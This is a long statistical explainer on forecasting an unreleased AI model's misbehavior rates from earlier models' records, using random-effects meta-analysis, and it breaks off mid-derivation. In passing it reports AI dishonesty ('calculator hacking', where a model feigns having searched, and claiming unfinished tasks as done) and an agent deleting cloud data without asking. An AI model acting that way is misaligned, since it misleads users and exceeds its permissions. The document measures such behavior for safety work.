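# Forecasting the Risk of a New AI Model from the Safety Record of Earlier Models

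## The forecasting problem and the statistics it uses

Companies that develop AI chatbots replace their models every few months. After releasing a model, a developer can sample real conversations and count how often the model misbehaves, such as by writing hateful text or claiming to have finished a task that it left undone. A new model has no such conversations before release, but the developer has a safety record of its earlier models' misbehavior rates, along with the counts and amount of use behind them. Statistical methods can use this record to forecast a range for the new model's misbehavior rate, with a stated probability that the rate will fall within it.

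In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published such a record for four successive OpenAI models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. One category, "hate", covers abusive, demeaning or violent content aimed at protected groups. The first three models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, produced it at rates of 11.4, 38.0 and 17.8 per 100,000 replies. The simplest forecast for the fourth, GPT-5.4, is the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that a new model's rate will equal the previous model's and so gives 17.8. The average of the three earlier rates is 22.4. After release, GPT-5.4's rate was 39.0, higher than that of any of the earlier three.

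A method could have predicted 39.0 from those three numbers only by luck. It can, however, produce a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty about the next model and narrow enough to be useful. To do that, it has to separate differences caused by chance in the sampling from real differences between the models.

### Events, exposure and rates

In this example, an event is a reply that an automated grader (another AI model with written instructions) labels as hate, and the exposure is the number of replies examined. The rate is events divided by exposure. Developers also test models on prompts they have picked for difficulty, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for a newer model, warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. The events may be of the same kind as in ordinary use, but the exposure consists of replies to harder prompts,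 so the rates are not comparable.

Forecasters want to know the true rate of a misbehavior, its long-run frequency in the model's real use, which can differ from the rate in a sample. Health statisticians make the same distinction even when they count every death in a country. *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, a technical report by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues at the US National Center for Health Statistics, treats the number of deaths in a year as one of many results that could have arisen under the same circumstances. For rare events, the typical size of this chance variation, called the standard error, is the square root of the count. As a fraction of the count, it is one divided by that square root.

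A count of 20 is therefore uncertain by about 22 percent, and a count of 100 by 10 percent. Exposure affects relative uncertainty only by changing the count, so 20 events in 200,000 replies and 20 events in 20 million replies give very different rates with the same relative uncertainty. For data up to 2022, the US agency printed an asterisk in place of any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, which corresponds to a relative error of 23 percent or more. Kochanek and colleagues call that limit convenient and "somewhat arbitrary".

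The table applies this arithmetic to the hate category. The rates and sample sizes come from Williams and colleagues. We calculated the other columns, and for the last one we used the method that Kochanek and colleagues apply to small counts.

| Model | Hate rate per 100,000 replies | Conversations sampled | Approximate events | Relative error | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
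| GPT-5 | 11.4 | 200,000 | 23 | 21% | 7.3 to 17.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.0 | 200,000 | 76 | 11% | 29.9 to 47.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 | 200,000 | 36 | 17% | 12.6 to 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 700,000 | 273 | 6% | 34.5 to 43.9 |

If we took many samples under the same conditions and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The event counts are reconstructions. They assume one graded reply per conversation, because the graders labeled only the last reply, and they use published sample sizes that are round numbers. The source gives GPT-5 a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for extremist content, but a single event in 200,000 replies would be a rate of 0.5 per 100,000. Some of the rates may therefore be based on more replies than the listed samples contain, in which case the true sampling errors are smaller than those in the table.

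### Why rates become logarithms

Misbehavior rates span a huge range. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000, and the rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 88.7 to 110.2. Sexual content had the larger absolute increase, 21.5 against 3.8, but its rate grew by a factor of only 1.2, while the rate of extremist content grew more than fivefold. Williams and colleagues judge forecasts mainly by the factor by which they miss, because in practice they care about multiplicative errors large enough to materially change how much of a given harm to expect.

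Multiplying a rate by a given factor always changes its logarithm by the same amount. Doubling a rate adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm, whether the rate goes from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200, and halving it subtracts 0.69. On a logarithmic scale, a forecast that is too high by a factor of 1.5 therefore has the same size of error as one that is too low by that factor. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language summary of the same research, gives the example of a rate of 10 in 100,000, for which forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are equally wrong.

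Working with the logarithm of the rate has two further advantages. The standard deviation of the log rate is roughly the relative error of the count, so a count of 20 gives a standard deviation of about 0.22. A range calculated on the log scale also stays above zero when converted back to a rate, whereas a symmetric range around a small rate can extend below zero. However, zero has no logarithm, so categories with no observed events are awkward to handle.

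### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics represents what someone knows about a true rate as a probability distribution over its possible values. The prior is this distribution before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the rate. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution after seeing the data.

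GPT-5 had 23 hate events in 200,000 replies. If the true rate were 11.5 per 100,000, about 8 percent of samples that size would contain exactly 23 events. If the true rate were 20, about one in 870 would. The likelihood of 11.5 is therefore about 70 times that of 20. For the prior, Williams and colleagues use the standard Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half an event and half a non-event to the sample. The posterior then has a mean of 23.5 in 200,001, or 11.75 per 100,000, and by our calculation 95 percent of its probability lies between 7.5 and 17.0. That range is close to the interval in the table, which used no prior.

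The choice of prior hardly matters with 23 events, but it determines the estimate when there are none. Zero events in 200,000 replies give a posterior mean of 0.25 per 100,000 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.5 per 100,000 under Laplace's prior, the other common default, which adds one event and one non-event. Both priors are defensible, but their estimates differ by a factor of two because the data provide so little information about the rate.

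### Variation within a model and between models

Everything so far concerns one model at a time. A model-specific posterior is the posterior for the true rate of a model already observed, and more data can make it as narrow as we like. Another million conversations with GPT-5.1 would determine that model's hate rate almost exactly, but would provide very little information about GPT-5.4's.

In the table, GPT-5.1's interval does not overlap with GPT-5's or GPT-5.2's. Kochanek and colleagues treat intervals that do not overlap as evidence of a real difference, and sampling chance alone cannot plausibly produce such gaps. If we assumed even so that the first three models shared a single true rate, pooling their replies would give about 135 events in 600,000, or 22.5 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from 18.9 to 26.6 (our calculation). That estimate looks precise, but GPT-5.4's rate of 39.0 is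 far above the interval.

A random-effects model corrects the mistake by giving each AI model its own true rate and treating those rates as draws from a common distribution. The standard deviation of the true log rates is called the between-model spread, written τ (tau). A τ of 0.7 would mean that models typically differ from the middle of the distribution by a factor of about two. Larger samples reduce the sampling error within each model but do not change τ.

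Williams and colleagues tracked the rates week by week and found that the median variation within a single deployment exceeded the median change from one deployment to the next, although the largest changes came between deployments. Users' habits shift, and OpenAI adjusts its models' standing instructions after release. So part of the difference between two models' measured rates may reflect when the samples were taken.

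### The origin in meta-analysis

Medical statisticians developed these methods for clinical trials. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same treatment, which rarely agree exactly because each has a limited number of patients and because the patients, doses and follow-up times differ. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (Riley, Higgins and Deeks, 2011) compares two invented sets of ten studies of a blood-pressure drug. Both sets give a summary effect of −0.33 on a standardized scale, where negative numbers favor the drug, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.48 to −0.18. In one set the studies differ only by chance, so the summary effect applies to all of them. In the other, real differences between the studies account for 71 percent of the variation, so the summary is only the average of effects that vary from study to study.

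Someone about to use the drug in a new setting needs a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true effect in a new study with a stated probability, rather than the average effect. In the second set the interval runs from −0.76 to 0.09, so in some settings the drug may not work at all. People who read or write meta-analyses easily miss this distinction. Riley and colleagues checked 44 published reviews, all of which used random effects, and found that none correctly described its summary as an average.

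In one of their real examples, twelve trials of inpatient rehabilitation for elderly patients gave an average odds ratio of 1.36, meaning that rehabilitation multiplied the odds of functional improvement by 1.36. The confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 1.71 and the prediction interval from 0.70 to 2.64. Because the prediction interval is symmetric on the log scale, both ends lie a factor of about 1.94 from the average. The treatment helps on average, but the prediction interval extends below 1, so it could still fail in the next hospital.

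In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) argue for putting prediction first because people review past research mostly to apply it to future cases. They call predictive distributions "potentially the most relevant and complete statistical inferences" that a random-effects analysis can yield. A predictive distribution is the full set of probabilities used to calculate the ends of a prediction interval. It has to allow for uncertainty about the average, the spread between studies, and uncertainty in the estimate of that spread. Higgins and colleagues also advise predicting the true effect in a new study rather than the estimate the study will report, since that estimate depends on how many patients the study happens to enroll.

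In the AI case, each released model takes the place of a study, its misbehavior rate takes the place of the treatment effect, and the unreleased model is the new study. The predictive distribution describes the unreleased model's true rate, given the record of the earlier models. The method applies only if we judge the models exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data we have no reason to expect one model's rate to be higher than another's. There is also much less data. In March 2026 the GPT-5 record contained three models, which matches the minimum number of studies that Riley and colleagues set for a prediction interval. They warn that an interval based on so few studies may be very wide.

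### What it means for a forecast to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often events occur. For example, about 80 percent of the events to which she gives an 80 percent probability should occur. The equivalent for intervals is coverage, which is how often the intervals built by a given method contain the true value. 90 percent prediction intervals should contain the new model's true rate 90 percent of the time.

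Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts. GPT-5.4's hate rate could fall outside a perfectly good 90% interval, as one rate in ten should, and a single rate falling inside would prove just as little. Calibration is also different from accuracy. OpenAI uses the term "rate calibration" for how close its estimates were to the rates it later observed, and the median error of 1.5 times that it reports is a measure of accuracy. Its estimates were single numbers without stated probabilities, so they can't be tested for calibration in the statistical sense. A forecaster can also be well calibrated and nearly useless, if her intervals span a factor of a thousand. Testing calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which is a serious difficulty when a developer releases only a handful of models.

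### From a rate to a risk

A misbehavior rate is one of the things needed to estimate risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A rate per 100,000 replies measures neither directly, because a hateful reply may hurt someone or nobody may take it seriously, and the number of such replies depends on how much people use the model.

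Changes in how much a model is used can outweigh changes in its misbehavior rate. In 2026 OpenAI announced more than one billion active users across its products, according to CTV News. If each of a billion people received a single reply from a model with GPT-5.4's measured hate rate, about 390,000 of those replies would count as hate. This figure is our illustration, not an estimate of actual events, because Williams and colleagues measured only part of ChatGPT's traffic and left out business customers, among others. If a developer halves a model's misbehavior rate while use of the model doubles, the number of events stays the same.

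Severity needs to be measured separately from frequency. GPT-5.4 produced hate and "calculator hacking" at nearly the same rate, 39.0 and 35.2 per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means using a web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though the model had run a search. It is dishonest but usually harmless, and few people would consider the two equally serious.

OpenAI grades misbehavior by its newer models on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran a deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Across 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, an automated monitor flagged Astra at severity 1 or 2 in 13.62 percent of tasks and at severity 3 or higher in 34 tasks, or 0.063 percent. On the same tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or higher.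 Level 3 covers acts such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking the user. Because almost all flags are minor, a single rate for all of them could fall while serious ones became more common. A risk forecast therefore needs separate rates for different levels of severity, but the rates for severe misbehavior are based on small counts. A count of 34 has a relative standard error of about 17 percent, and differences between Astra and the next model add further uncertainty.

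## Assembling the safety record: which models and which numbers

A developer forecasting a new model's misbehavior rate first has to decide which earlier models to include and which of their numbers to compare. Medical reviewers make a similar decision when they choose which trials to combine. They rely on exchangeability, a condition that also has to hold for AI models.

### What exchangeability requires

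Let θ₁, …, θₖ be the true log rates of k models. A forecaster treats the models as exchangeable if her joint probability distribution for these rates stays the same however she shuffles the labels:

p(θ₁, …, θₖ) = p(θ_π(1), …, θ_π(k)) for every permutation π

For two models A and B, this means she considers "A above 30 per 100,000 and B below 10" exactly as probable as "B above 30 and A below 10". She can still expect the two rates to differ. She can also use one rate to estimate the other, so that a high rate for A raises her estimate for B. She could not use the record of past models for forecasting without this link.

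Higgins and colleagues explain that, under broad conditions, exchangeable effects behave like independent draws from a common distribution with unknown parameters. This is the random-effects model, so a forecaster who accepts exchangeability has a reason to use it. The forecaster chooses the shape of the distribution separately, such as a normal curve for the log rates.

The formal definition of exchangeability requires more than not knowing which model's rate will be higher. Suppose three models are minor revisions of one another and a fourth was built from scratch. A forecaster may not know whether the fourth will misbehave more or less than the others, but still expect its rate to be farther from theirs than theirs are from each other. Swapping the fourth label with one of the first three then changes her joint distribution over the rates, so the four models are not exchangeable.

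Exchangeability describes what the forecaster knows, and it doesn't require the models to be drawn at random. Higgins and colleagues say a common misinterpretation of random effects is that the studies were sampled from a population of studies, since researchers design each new study in light of earlier ones. AI developers design new models in light of earlier ones too. Two people can reasonably disagree about whether models are exchangeable. An outsider might treat four models as exchangeable, while an engineer who knows that the latest one had extra training against hateful text would expect its hate rate to be lower.

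The engineer can instead assume partial exchangeability, meaning that the models are exchangeable once she has accounted for the known difference. In a regression, for example, the part of each log rate that the known features don't explain would be exchangeable. But with three or four models, she has very little data for estimating the effect of the extra training.

### Revisions, new training runs and rivals

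A point release, in which a developer revises an existing model and changes the number after the decimal point, is the easiest case because the developer, the users and most of the training methods stay the same. But developers often revise a model to fix a problem. If they set out to correct a version that writes too much hateful text, exchangeability fails for hate but may still hold for self-harm, so forecasters have to judge it separately for each category.

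Forecasting is harder when the new model comes from a new pretraining run. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Models from the same run probably resemble each other more than they resemble models from another run, so their rates vary both between runs and between releases from the same run. A forecaster with four releases from a single run can learn something about the variation between releases, but she can't estimate the variation between runs from one run.

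A rival company's model also differs in its users, the rules about what it may write and usually the grader. Outsiders cannot easily correct for these differences, because each company keeps its users' conversations private. A forecaster could still use a rival's record to estimate how much rates of misbehavior tend to change from one model to the next, without assuming that the two companies' models misbehave equally often.

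### How launch regulators choose comparable vehicles

US launch regulators face the same choice for rockets. Section 450.131 of the federal regulations (eCFR) requires anyone planning a launch to estimate the probability of failure. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the estimate must account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once a vehicle has flown twice, the estimate must account for all of its own flights in a statistically valid way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) announced in March that it now issues all launch licenses under the part of the regulations that contains this rule.

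The FAA explains "similar circumstances" in its draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, announced in the Federal Register (2025). It tells operators to compare the vehicles' design and history, how rigorously the developers worked on reliability, and the organizations, including their experience and safety culture. For instance, companies that launch early and learn from failures have generally had more failures on their first flights than traditional government programs.

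A vehicle's earlier flights remain relevant after minor changes, such as refined guidance software, but a new developer or a new type of propulsion can make them less relevant or irrelevant. The FAA gives the step from SpaceX's Falcon 9 v1.0 to v1.1 as an example of a significant upgrade, even though the version number rose by only 0.1. The names GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are an equally poor guide to how much OpenAI changed. The FAA also treats repairs after an accident as part of a vehicle's normal evolution, which in most cases should not reduce the weight of past flights. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not drop an unfavorable rate from its record just because it had since patched the model.

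The guidance includes a statistical check on the choice of comparison group. Of the 67 first and second flights of new operators' new vehicles, 19 failed, or 28 percent. The FAA sorted these flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. One group failed in 10 of 14 flights (71 percent), and the other two in 4 of 27 (15 percent) and 5 of 26 (19 percent). The agency calculated a posterior for each group with the Jeffreys prior. The posterior for the worst group barely overlapped with the other two, which overlapped so much that the agency saw no grounds for separating them. The pooled figure of 28 percent would understate the risk of failure for an operator in the worst group by more than half.

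That check needs dozens of flights, so a developer with four models cannot test its groupings this way. It has to justify them using what it knows about how it built the models.

Even after a new rocket has some flights of its own, the FAA wants operators to keep using similar vehicles' flights until the new rocket's record clearly differs. It also suggests that operators review their method, including their choice of similar vehicles, if their two latest failures are fewer than 1/(1.5 × P) flights apart, where P is the failure probability they had predicted. For a prediction of 8 percent, the threshold is about eight flights.

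The method's similarity weights transfer poorly to AI. Operators may give each past flight a weight from 0 to 1 according to its similarity, so a flight with weight 0.5 counts as half a flight. These weights mainly adjust for scarce data, which is the main problem with rockets. The larger problem with AI models is that plentiful data may describe the wrong model. For example, if we gave GPT-5 a weight of 0.5, its roughly 23 hate events in 200,000 replies would become 11.5 in 100,000. The rate would stay the same, and its relative error would grow only from 21 to about 30 percent. The weight would have to fall below a tenth for the uncertainty to match a typical difference of a factor of two between models.

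### "Similarly safe or safer"

In the European Union, similarity to an earlier model can excuse a developer from some checks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Developers who sign the code agree to consider information about "similar models", including results of monitoring after release, serious incidents and near misses, when they identify these risks.

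Developers that sign the Code of Practice also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can avoid this by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code. To show this, the developer needs comparable benchmark results and a similar architecture, and developers usually have that information only about their own models. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide to the same document, adds that developers need not publish summaries of their safety reports for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

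Hateful text is much less serious than the dangers the Code addresses, but OpenAI's record is a reason to be cautious about this kind of inference. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 about three months after GPT-5, and the newer model's measured hate rate was 3.3 times as high. The exemption is safe only if benchmark scores and architecture predict misbehavior in real use, and a developer can check that only by comparing them with measured rates.

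The words "or safer" also add an expectation about direction, which exchangeability rules out. Engineers often expect replacement software to be better than the original, and Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) examined how to assess its reliability in that case. Assuming that the new version is only as good as the old one can turn out to be optimistic once test results come in, even though it may seem cautious.

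Suppose, as an invented example, that an old model's misbehavior rate is equally likely to be 10 or 0.1 per 100,000 replies. We are certain that the new model is at least as good. If the old rate was 10, the new rate is 2, and if the old rate was 0.1, the new rate is the same. The new model then produces no misbehavior in 50,000 test replies. Its expected rate is now 0.63 per 100,000, because a model with a rate of 2 would still pass such a test 37 percent of the time. If we had reused the old model's distribution, the test would have all but ruled out the higher rate of 10, and the expected rate would have dropped to 0.17. The correct figure is nearly four times as high.

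Forecasters also need evidence before assuming that newer models are better. Of the 20 kinds of misbehavior that Williams and colleagues tracked, 13 were more common with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2, although two of these rose by only about 1 percent.

### Numbers that measure the same thing

Two models' rates are comparable only if the same grader produced them. When Williams and colleagues compared models on difficult test prompts, they had to recompute GPT-5's results because OpenAI had changed its graders since publishing the original scores. For the rates in real use, they had GPT-5 grade every model using the same instructions.

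A fixed grader can still make mistakes, and false alarms matter most when events are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would add about 10 events per 100,000 replies, close to GPT-5's measured hate rate of 11.4. If false alarms were equally common for every model, they would make the models look more alike than they are. A grader that misses half of all hateful replies distorts the comparison less because it halves every rate and leaves the ratios unchanged. Both errors are harder to correct for if newer models write in a style that the grader judges differently.

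The definition of an event also has to stay the same from model to model. In launch regulation, a rocket that drops debris outside the planned area has failed even if it delivers its satellite. A satellite that reaches orbit and then doesn't work is not counted as a failure, because the estimate concerns danger to the public. Under the eCFR text, an anomaly that did no harm also counts if it could send debris off course on a similar future mission. AI developers have to settle similar questions, such as whether a hateful reply counts when the user asked for it as part of a novel. If they change the answer between models, the rates can't be combined into a single record.

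Rates also depend on how people use a model, and results on difficult prompts can differ from real use even in the direction of change. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use but rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent on prompts chosen for difficulty. Excluding extremism, for which every score on the difficult prompts was zero, Williams and colleagues list 24 changes. The difficult prompts showed the right direction for 16 of these, compared with about 12 expected from guessing.

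Finally, calculating a misbehavior rate requires knowing how much a model was used, as well as how often it misbehaved. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* recommends that developers study incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI. These can reveal kinds of misbehavior that nobody had thought to look for. But the number of reports depends on the misbehavior rate, the amount of use, and the share of cases that someone notices and reports. Suppose one model has 40 reports and another has 10, but the first was used ten times as much. If the same share of cases was reported for both, the first model's misbehavior rate would be 0.4 times the second's. Equal reporting is unlikely, though, since journalists and users watch a famous product more closely.

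Denominators also come in different units. We cannot convert a rate per reply into a rate per conversation unless we know whether the bad replies cluster in a few long conversations or are spread across many.

### The record of four OpenAI models

The table shows the measured rates per 100,000 replies for the four models. Williams and colleagues published the rates, dates and sample sizes. We calculated the last column by dividing each category's highest rate by its lowest.

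| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling period | Aug 7 to Nov 11, 2025 | Nov 12 to Dec 9, 2025 | Dec 11, 2025 to Jan 31, 2026 | Mar 12 to 26, 2026 | |
| Conversations (approx.) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 | |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | 2.1 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 3.4 |
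| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 2.2 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 1.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 5.1 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 2.7 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

The rates cover only conversations with the "Thinking" versions of OpenAI's models, which reason before replying, and only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, outside software that calls the models directly, and the coding product Codex. They also left out conversations with attached files, which their software could not process. A forecast based on this table applies only to the kinds of use it covers, so it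 would not cover a new model's work as a coding agent, for example.

We left out extremism, the ninth category for which the source gives rates for all four models, because GPT-5's rate of 0.1 per 100,000 is too low for a sample of about 200,000 replies. The next rate is 2.0, so the increase would be the largest jump in the table on a logarithmic scale, and it would depend on a count we cannot reconstruct.

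The GPT-5.2 rates suggest that the listed sample sizes are also too small for some of the other rates. The source gives each GPT-5.2 rate both as observed and with the half event that the Jeffreys prior adds. In a sample of 200,000 replies, half an event would add 0.25 per 100,000, but the two versions never differ by more than 0.1, and in several categories they are identical. By our calculation, differences this small would require more than 500,000 replies. We keep the listed sizes for the remaining eight categories, so we probably overestimate the sampling error.

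The table also allows a rough check of whether the four models are exchangeable. If they were, and their samples were equally large, all 24 possible orderings of their rates would be equally likely. A category's rate would then rise at every step or fall at every step in 2 of the 24 orderings. Three of the eight categories show such a pattern, with violence rising throughout and non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm falling. If the categories were independent, three or more would do so by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

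They are not independent, however, because the same change in a model or its users can affect several categories at once. Some of the steps are also tiny, such as the one from 11.3 to 11.4 for violence. The check is therefore only weak evidence that the order of release matters, and the direction differs between categories, with newer models safer on self-harm but less safe on violence.

### Changes while a model is in use

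The differences between columns reflect changes in users' requests and in the system prompt (OpenAI's standing instructions to the model), as well as changes in the models. The sampling periods also differ greatly in length. GPT-5's rates are averages over 14 weeks, while GPT-5.4's come from two weeks, starting a week after its release. A brief surge of unusual requests could therefore strongly affect GPT-5.4's rates but would largely average out in GPT-5's.

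Williams and colleagues could not include GPT-5.4 in their weekly comparison because its sampling period was too short. For the other three models, they found that the median category varied more within a deployment than between deployments. This probably overstates how much real conditions changed from week to week. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations, spread evenly over its 14 weeks, come to about 14,000 a week, which at the average rate would contain between one and two hateful replies. Weekly rates based on counts that small would vary widely even if nothing changed. Larger samples would help, but a weekly rate would still be much noisier than the rate for a whole deployment.

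Deployment simulation gives better evidence about the effect of traffic, because it can run the same model on two sets of conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's period and from its own, with everything else held fixed. The largest difference between the two rates in any category was a factor of about 2.5. For comparison, the real rates of the four models differ by a factor of 2.5 or less in five of the table's eight categories.

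We can write the measured log rate of a model as a sum:

measured log rate = model's own tendency + conditions during sampling + sampling chance

Larger samples shrink only the last term, so the between-model spread, τ, includes both differences between the models and differences between the conditions in which people used them.

For forecasting, it makes sense to include the conditions in τ, because the new model will also meet changing requests and revised instructions. A forecaster who removed them would get a range too narrow for the rate in real use. But including them mixes the effects of training and traffic, which makes it harder to judge from τ whether a new training method made a model safer. The record is also a poor guide if conditions are about to change in a new way, such as when a developer gives its chatbot access to users' email.

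### Models that never enter the record

If a developer holds a model back from release because it misbehaves too often, no one can measure how often it misbehaves in real use. The record then contains only models that passed the developer's checks.

For example, suppose that the true log rates of candidate models follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, and that a developer's tests block every candidate with more than about twice the median rate. The developer would hold back 16 percent of candidates, and the standard deviation among the released models would be only 0.56. A forecaster who fitted a normal curve to a long record of released models would estimate about a 5 percent chance that the next candidate exceeds the limit, when the real chance is 16 percent (our calculation).

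The record is less misleading for predicting how a model will behave if it passes the same checks as its predecessors, since the released models went through the same selection. It is most misleading when the developer uses it to decide whether those checks are necessary, because the released models may have low rates as a result of the checks, and a candidate that skips them has not been through the same selection.

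Rocket records have a similar but smaller gap. Under the launch rule in the eCFR, a flight begins at liftoff, so a rocket that engineers stop on the pad isn't counted. A failure after liftoff does stay in the record.

AI developers could fill part of the gap by keeping the simulated rates for models they hold back, along with their reasons for holding each one back. Those rates would need adjusting before they could be compared with rates from real use. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and Williams and colleagues later measured 35.2.

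## From past rates to a forecast for the next model

Before GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI's record for hate consisted of three measured rates: 11.4, 38.0 and 17.8 per 100,000 replies. A random-effects model turns such a record into separate probability distributions for the true rate of a model already in use, the average across models, and the true rate of the next model. Only the last is a forecast, and it is by far the widest. The calculations for hate below are ours and assume that the models are exchangeable.

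### The two-level model

Let yᵢ be the natural logarithm of model i's measured rate, and θᵢ the logarithm of its true rate. The random-effects model has two levels:

yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, sᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. The upper line describes how sampling scatters a measured log rate around its true value, with standard error sᵢ, which is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events. The lower line describes how the models' true log rates scatter around an average, μ, with a standard deviation of τ, the between-model spread.

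The two lines together imply that measured log rates scatter around μ with variance sᵢ² + τ². Measured rates therefore vary more than true rates do, and we can estimate τ² by subtracting the sampling variance from the total variance.

The three log rates are 2.43, 3.64 and 2.88. Their average is 2.98, which corresponds to 19.8 per 100,000, and their variance is 0.371. With about 23, 76 and 36 events, the sampling variances are 0.043, 0.013 and 0.028, or 0.028 on average. Sampling error therefore accounts for only about 8 percent of the variance. Subtracting the sampling variance gives a τ of 0.59, and ignoring it gives 0.61. We use 0.61 for simplicity. With that value, a model's true rate typically differs from the middle of the distribution by a factor of about 1.8.

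### The true rate of a model already in use

For GPT-5.1 we have two sources of information: its own sample, and what the other models suggest about a typical rate. If we knew μ and τ, the lower line of the model would serve as a prior for θᵢ and the upper line as the likelihood. Multiplying the two gives another normal distribution, with

mean = (1 − Bᵢ) × yᵢ + Bᵢ × μ, where Bᵢ = sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + τ²)

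variance = 1 / (1/sᵢ² + 1/τ²)

The estimate moves from the measured log rate toward the average, and Bᵢ is the fraction of the distance it moves. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It is stronger when the sample is smaller or the models are more alike.

For event counts, sᵢ² is about one divided by the count, so 1/sᵢ² is about the count itself. Similarly, 1/τ² expresses the information from other models as a number of events. With a τ of 0.61, 1/τ² is 2.7, so the average across models carries as much information as 2.7 observed events. GPT-5.1 has 76 events, so the weight on the average, B, is 2.7/(2.7 + 76), or 3.4 percent.

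| Model | Events | Weight on the average | Measured rate | Estimate after shrinkage | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 | 10.5% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 8 to 18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76 | 3.4% | 38.0 | 37.2 | 30 to 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 | 7.0% | 17.8 | 17.9 | 13 to 25 |

The ranges include a small extra term, Bᵢ² times the variance of the estimated average, because we do not know μ exactly. van Aert, Schmid and colleagues (2021) derive this formula in both a Bayesian and a non-Bayesian way in *Study specific prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*. They also show that, with two or more studies and a known τ, the shrunken estimate always has a smaller error variance than the study's own estimate.

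Shrinkage can change estimates drastically when studies are small and similar. In one example, van Aert and colleagues combine ten trials comparing two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, with an estimated τ² of only 0.004. Shrinkage reversed the sign of two trials' estimates, so those trials now favored the other treatment. Van Aert and colleagues advise analysts to show shrunken estimates only alongside the original ones.

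Shrinkage changes little in OpenAI's record because the samples are large and the models really differ. The model-specific posterior for GPT-5.1 is therefore almost the same as the range estimated from its own 76 events alone.

### The average across models

If we knew τ, the posterior for μ would also be normal. Röver (2017), in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package*, gives its mean and variance for a flat prior on μ:

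mean = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

variance = 1 / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

If all models shared a single true rate, GPT-5.1 would get 56 percent of the weight on the log scale, because it has 76 of the 135 events. In the random-effects model, GPT-5.1 gets 35 percent, GPT-5 gets 32 percent and GPT-5.2 gets 33 percent, because even a very large sample from GPT-5.1 describes only one model.

The weights are nearly equal, so we use the plain average of the three log rates, 2.98. Its standard error is 0.609/√3, or 0.351. But that figure depends on our estimate of τ, which comes from three models and could be badly wrong. To allow for this, we replace the normal distribution with a t distribution, which has a similar bell shape but more probability in the tails, far from the center. The tails get heavier as its one parameter, the degrees of freedom, decreases.

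With three models there are two degrees of freedom, so a 95% range extends 4.30 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. The range for the average is then 4.4 to 90 per 100,000. This t distribution is exact if we ignore sampling error, use flat priors for μ and log τ, and assume the true log rates are normally distributed. With so few models, other priors for τ can give very different answers.

### The true rate of the next model

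The next model's true log rate, θ_new, is a new draw from N(μ, τ²). Since we know neither μ nor τ, we average that normal distribution over all their plausible values, weighting each pair by its posterior probability:

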